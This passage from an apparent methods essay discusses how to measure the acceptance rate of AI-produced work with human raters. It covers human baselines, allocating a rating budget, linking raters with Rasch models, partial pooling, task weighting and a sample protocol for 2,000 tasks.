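Failures also add up when a job chains several tasks together. Suppose the system matches the invoices, prepares the payment list, updates the accounts and writes to the suppliers, and each step has an 82% chance of being usable. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole job succeeds 45% of the time. If the system tends to fail at every step in the same difficult weeks, the success rate could be as high as 82%. A person who checks each step can prevent errors from spreading, but the time this takes reduces the savings.

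The long tasks in the study by Mertens and colleagues do not behave like chains of independent short ones. The acceptance rate is about 60% for a task of median length and, on the fitted curve, 54% for one ten times as long. If the longer task were a chain of ten independent median-length tasks, its acceptance rate would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

Mertens and colleagues offer a model in which a system succeeds if it completes every critical step before making a fatal error. In this model, the curve is flat if longer tasks have only slightly more critical steps, or if the number of steps a system can manage varies widely between attempts. The curve could also be flat because raters see only a short final answer and overlook broken steps. The acceptance rate for long tasks is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which each deliverable depends on the previous one.

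### When good work fails

A rejection can also mislead. When new experts re-rated only GPT-5's losses in GDPval, 23% of the re-ratings favored GPT-5. This doesn't show that the original graders were too strict, because re-rating only the losses can only raise the win rate. If the new experts had also re-rated the wins, they would have overturned some of those too. If they had been as strict overall as the original graders, the two kinds of change would have canceled out and left the win rate at 39%.

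A better test of a standard is whether competent human work meets it. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which their projects had already merged. The maintainers may have made mistakes, or the projects' standards may have risen since. Either way, a reader who saw only that maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches would underestimate the model, because they accepted only 68% of the human ones. The true human rate may be even lower, since the maintainers could have recognized some of the merged patches. Human work also fell short of a perfect score in PPT-EVAL and FinProBench.

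GDPval includes human work in every comparison but doesn't measure whether that work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations ignore the possibility that the professional's deliverable is also poor. If 29% of the professionals' losing deliverables were unusable, the same share as for GPT-5, about 89% of all their deliverables would be usable, compared with 82% of GPT-5's. That difference would be much smaller than GPT-5's win rate of 39% suggests. The 29% for professionals is an assumption, but researchers could replace it with a measured figure by asking graders the same severity question about the professionals' work.

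The study by Mertens and colleagues lacks a human acceptance rate. Mixing average workers' answers with the AI answers would provide one, and would also reveal severe or lenient raters. The models' 60% would be close to human performance if raters accepted 68% of the workers' answers, but far below it if they accepted 95%.

The human control has to work under the same conditions as the AI system. In METR's study, agents had one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents.

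Missing context can cause failures that have little to do with ability. Suppose a company has agreed to pay one small supplier early, but nobody has written this down. The AI system's payment list leaves the supplier out, so the manager rejects the list. An experienced bookkeeper would have known about the agreement, but a temporary worker with the same files would probably have made the same mistake. Giving the task to both of them would show how much of the failure comes from missing information.

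Automated graders can also reject good work, for example if a test requires an error message to match the original word for word. METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests and found that the tests wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that overly strict tests did not cause most of the failures.

Comparing AI systems with human workers can show whether a standard is harder than the one people meet in practice, but not whether the standard is right. If bookkeepers and an AI system make duplicate payments equally often, the system is no worse than they are, but the company still needs someone to catch the duplicates.

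## Spreading raters over thousands of tasks

Researchers can pay for only a limited number of ratings, which they have to divide among tasks, instances of each task, runs of the AI system and raters. Human controls, repeated runs and second opinions all use up some of these ratings.

### What a fixed budget can buy

Suppose researchers test one AI system on n tasks, with i instances per task, r runs per instance and k raters per deliverable, and a different person gives each rating. The variance of the overall acceptance rate is then

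Var(task)/n + Var(instance)/(n × i) + Var(run)/(n × i × r) + Var(rating)/(n × i × r × k)

Var(rating) covers everything specific to the rater or the moment, such as strictness or a lapse of attention. The last term is divided by the total number of ratings, so it stays the same however the researchers split the budget. The other terms are smallest when n is as large as possible. If only the overall rate matters, the best design is therefore to rate as many tasks as possible, once each.

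The table compares three ways to allocate 12,000 ratings. It uses invented variances of .04 for tasks, .02 for instances, .04 for runs and .14 for ratings. They add up to .24, the variance of yes-or-no verdicts when raters accept 60% of the work. The last two columns give 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Tasks | Instances per task | Runs per instance | Raters per deliverable | Margin, overall rate | Margin, one task's rate |
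|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 45 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.1 | 19 |

The first design gives the most precise overall rate but almost no information about any single task. It isn't much more informative about single occupations. If the 6,000 tasks come from 800 occupations, each occupation gets 15 ratings, and its acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 27 points.

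These margins are calculated as if each of the 12,000 ratings came from a different person. If 60 people gave 200 ratings each, and differences in their general strictness added .05 to the rating variance, the margin for the overall rate in the first design would grow from 0.9 to 5.7 points, because those differences would average out over only 60 people.

### When more than ten raters are necessary

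Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. Their advice rests on research into a different kind of conclusion, so it doesn't necessarily rule out the first design in the table or the study by Mertens and colleagues.

That research, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to compare two AI models that label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, against human labels. One model's labels came from the same distribution as the human labels, and the researchers mixed noise into the other's. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show the first model to be better. The table gives that number and the best number of raters per item for two ways of scoring the models.

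| Material | Score: matching the majority's label | Score: matching the full split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
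| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

More than ten raters per item were needed to judge whether a model reproduces how people disagree about a text. To judge whether it matches the majority's label, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. More raters per item meant fewer items, and taking a majority also hid much of the worse model's noise. Pandita and colleagues have not checked the simulations against newly collected data, and they tested only one kind of noise.

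An acceptance rate is an average over many deliverables, so spreading ratings over more of them makes it more precise. The advice to collect many ratings per deliverable does apply to a claim about a single one, such as that 60% of buyers would accept a particular memo. The margin of error for that figure would be about 43 percentage points with five raters, 30 with ten, and 10 with a hundred.

Other studies also reach different answers because they ask different questions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. It compared the models' answers with the average human rating of each item. With 1,000 items, this comparison took at least 25 raters per item, according to Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware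 Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which is about ranking systems, found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading ratings over more items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested, although the paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

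The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as unrelated, even though one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real ratings. In the data on toxic comments, the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Telling two models apart by how often they matched the majority took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they took the batches into account. One rater per comment was still the best choice, so the remedy was to collect more ratings overall.

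### Linking raters who judge different work

Raters who judge mostly different work can still be compared if they also judge some of the same work. Suppose an insurance company tests AI-written letters to customers about their claims. Rater J gives letter 1 a 5 and letter 2 a 6. Rater K gives letter 2 an 8 and letter 3 a 7. Letter 3's score is two points higher than letter 1's, but K also scored letter 2 two points higher than J did. On J's scale, letter 3 would get a 5, the same as letter 1.

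One shared letter gives only a rough estimate of the difference between J and K. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate has an error of about 1.4 points. With six shared letters, the error falls to 0.6. Errors also add up along a chain in which J overlaps with K, K with L, and so on. After four links of six letters each, the error is about 1.2 points. Researchers can avoid long chains by giving every rater some of the same deliverables, so that any two raters can be compared directly.

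Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, combined both methods on a large scale. They had 11,143 people rate 50,070 social media comments, in roughly these steps:

1. They sorted the comments by how hateful they were likely to be and put them into groups of four that covered the whole range.
2. They randomly assigned each group to four batches, so that about four people would rate each comment, alongside different other comments each time.
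3. They gave each person 20 of these comments and six from a shared reference set.
4. They estimated every person's strictness and every comment's hatefulness together, and removed raters whose answers were of poor quality.

The reference comments took up 23% of each person's work, but they linked all the raters in one network, even though most pairs had few comments in common. Testing organizations face the same problem. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, studied how to link the many raters of a spoken English test when they overlap very little.

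### Estimating strictness with a Rasch model

With thousands of raters, researchers estimate all the differences at once, often with the **many-facet Rasch model**, which Linacre introduced in 1989. For AI work, it could take the form

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = A(system) − D(instance) − S(rater) − F(k)

P(k) is the probability of score k, and P(k − 1) that of the score just below it. A is the general quality of the system's work, D the difficulty of the task instance, and S the strictness of the rater. F(k) is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. Suppose A is 1.5, D is 0.5 and F(7) is 0.4. For a rater of average strictness (S = 0), the right side is 0.6, so a 7 is e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as likely as a 6. For a stricter rater with S = 1, the right side is −0.4, so a 7 is 0.67 times as likely as a 6.

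To fit the model, researchers need to know which system, instance and rater each score belongs to. They also need several scores from each rater and a connected network. Kennedy and colleagues estimated raters' strictness with a reliability of 94%, but each rater answered ten questions about each of 26 comments, or 260 in all. A rater who gives one score to each of five deliverables provides far less information.

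Raters don't have to agree for the model to work. Someone who is always two points stricter than everyone else is as useful as any other rater, because the researchers can correct for the strictness. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the model this way to adjust human ratings of AI-written summaries.

The model can also reveal problems with the scale itself. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate comments from Kennedy and colleagues' data. The AI models agreed closely on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of .758), but the values of F were out of order. This means some of the middle answers were never the most likely choice for any comment, so the five answers didn't work as five steps. The same check on the nine-point scale for AI work would show whether raters treat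 7, 8 and 9 as separate levels of quality.

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict about every kind of work and that this strictness stays the same over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions both assumptions. A paralegal may be strict about contracts and lenient about emails, or become stricter over an afternoon. Researchers can add such effects to the model, but they need more ratings to estimate them. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* notes that most scoring procedures collect only one or two ratings per performance, which makes these biases hard to detect.

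The model fails completely when no rater rates tasks from more than one occupation. If only lawyers rate legal tasks, and they rate nothing else, we can add 1 to S for every lawyer and subtract 1 from D for every legal task without changing any predicted probability. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* therefore treats connecting the raters as a step before applying a Rasch model.

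A multilevel model, which treats raters' strictness as random draws from one distribution, can still produce an estimate by assuming that lawyers and mechanics are equally strict on average. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, that assumption would attribute the whole 19-percentage-point gap between repair and legal work to the tasks, however many ratings they collected.

Two kinds of overlap can help compare how strict raters are across occupations. Raters from every occupation can score the same general office work, such as an email to staff about new opening hours, and people who have worked in two occupations can rate tasks from both. The second kind is better evidence, because lawyers' scores for the email only show how strict they are about emails. But few people have been both lawyers and mechanics, so it may be more practical to link those occupations through ones in between,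 such as insurance adjusting.

Even a fully connected network measures only relative strictness, so researchers also need some work with trustworthy expert scores.

### Occupations with few ratings

An occupation with 15 ratings can have an acceptance rate of 80% largely by luck. **Partial pooling** moves such a figure toward the average of similar occupations, and moves it further when there are fewer ratings:

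pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true rates within the group, and SE is the standard error of the occupation's own rate. Suppose the job family averages 60%, the true rates of its occupations have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the occupation's standard error is 13.7 points, as it would be with 15 ratings in the first design above. Then w is .26, and the pooled rate is 65%.

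The effect is smaller for whole job families. The table applies the formula to three of the 22 families in Mertens and colleagues' data. The families' average rate is 62.2%. If five verdicts from one person contain as much information as 2.5 independent ones, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points.

| Job family | Ratings | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
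| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | .97 | 56% |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | .77 | 53% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | .52 | 65% |

Pooling reduces the typical error across many occupations, but it makes an unusual occupation look more ordinary than it is. A study should therefore also publish the original rates and the number of raters in each occupation. Pooling also can't correct for a profession whose raters grade more strictly than those in other professions.

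### Which tasks should count most

An overall acceptance rate also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose that in a year an office manager answers 250 questions about leave, at ten minutes each, and plans one office move, which takes 120 hours. Raters accept 80% of an AI system's answers about leave and 40% of its plans for office moves.

| Weight | Acceptance rate | What the rate describes |
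|---|---|---|
| Each task equally | 60% | Kinds of task |
| How often the task occurs | 80% | Occasions on which someone does a task |
| Hours spent on the task | 50% | Working time |

Measuring working time requires the last rate, which would also have to be multiplied by the number of people in each occupation. Weighting by importance is harder, because a rare task such as writing an evacuation plan may matter a great deal even though it takes few hours. Mertens and colleagues asked participants how often they do each task, so they could publish a version of their 60% figure weighted by frequency.

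Unequal weights make a rate less precise. If 200 of 2,000 tasks count ten times as much as the others, the result is about as precise as one from 662 equally weighted tasks:

effective number of tasks = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Researchers can avoid most of this loss by sampling the heavily weighted tasks more often. They weight each task by its importance to the final figure divided by its chance of selection, so that its importance isn't counted twice. Kennedy and colleagues similarly oversampled the rarer kinds of comment, and kept every comment's chance of selection above zero so that weights could restore the original mix.

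### Correcting quick ratings with thorough ones

Researchers can have ordinary raters judge every deliverable quickly and experts judge a random subsample thoroughly. The corrected acceptance rate is

quick rate for all deliverables + (expert rate − quick rate) in the subsample

Suppose quick raters accept 66% of 4,000 deliverables. In a random subsample of 300, they accept 65% and experts accept 54%, a difference of 11 percentage points. The corrected rate for all 4,000 is therefore 66 − 11 = 55%. This correction assumes that the experts are right, whereas the correction based on planted errors assumes that those errors resemble real ones.

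The quick ratings may add little precision. If quick raters and experts disagree on 25% of the subsample, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for the 300 expert verdicts alone. If they disagree on 13%, the margin falls to 4.0 points. Quick ratings are more useful for comparing job families, as long as the raters are about equally lenient in each. Researchers can check this only if the subsample includes enough work from every family.

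### A protocol for 2,000 tasks

The following plan tests one AI system with 12,000 ratings.

1. **Sampling.** Draw 200 occupations from all job families, with a higher chance for those with more total working hours, and ten tasks from each. Record every task's chance of selection, and fix the rule for excluding physical tasks in advance. People who do the job then write two instances of each task from their own work.
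2. **Repeated runs.** Run the system once on all 4,000 instances. Choose 500 tasks at random and run it twice more on one instance of each.
3. **Blind human controls.** Have a worker from the occupation do each of these 500 instances, with the same files and a single attempt. Convert all the deliverables to the same format and remove signs of who made them.
4. **Raters.** Recruit three experienced raters per occupation, assign work to them at random and shuffle the order. If a rater has to judge two versions of the same instance, put them in separate sessions.
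5. **Overlap.** Have all three raters judge the human deliverable and the system's first attempt for the 500 instances. Give each rater five of 40 common deliverables that experts have scored, and recruit some raters who can judge two occupations.
6. **Checks.** Give each rater one sound test deliverable and one with a planted error. Have experts thoroughly review 300 of the system's first attempts, chosen at random.

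| Use | Ratings |
|---|---|
| One rating of each first attempt | 4,000 |
| Two further runs on 500 instances, one rating each | 1,000 |
| Two further ratings of the first attempt on those instances | 1,000 |
| Human deliverables for those instances, three ratings each | 1,500 |
| Five common deliverables for each of 600 raters | 3,000 |
| Two test deliverables for each rater | 1,200 |
| Thorough expert reviews | 300 |
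| Total | 12,000 |

Only a third of the ratings go directly into the headline rate. With the invented variances used above, its margin would be about 2.6 points before weighting. A single occupation's margin would still exceed 30 points, mostly because it has only three raters, so the study should report results by job family instead. The human controls would probably cost more than the ratings. Task instances in the study by Mertens and colleagues take a person 10.6 hours on average, so 500 would take about 5,300 hours.

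The published results should include:

- the share of AI and human deliverables at each point of the scale, so that readers can apply their own cut-off
- the acceptance rate with tasks weighted equally and by working hours, before and after the experts' correction
- the share of the 500 instances on which raters accepted at least one of the three runs, and the share on which they accepted all three
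- agreement between raters on passes and on failures, and how often they accepted the planted errors
- the estimated variances for tasks, instances, runs and raters, which other researchers need to plan their own studies
- each job family's original and pooled rates, with the number of raters

The researchers should also release every individual score with an anonymous code for the rater. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets suitable for their study because public benchmarks often leave out such codes. Without the codes, nobody can tell whether 12,000 ratings came from 600 people or 60.
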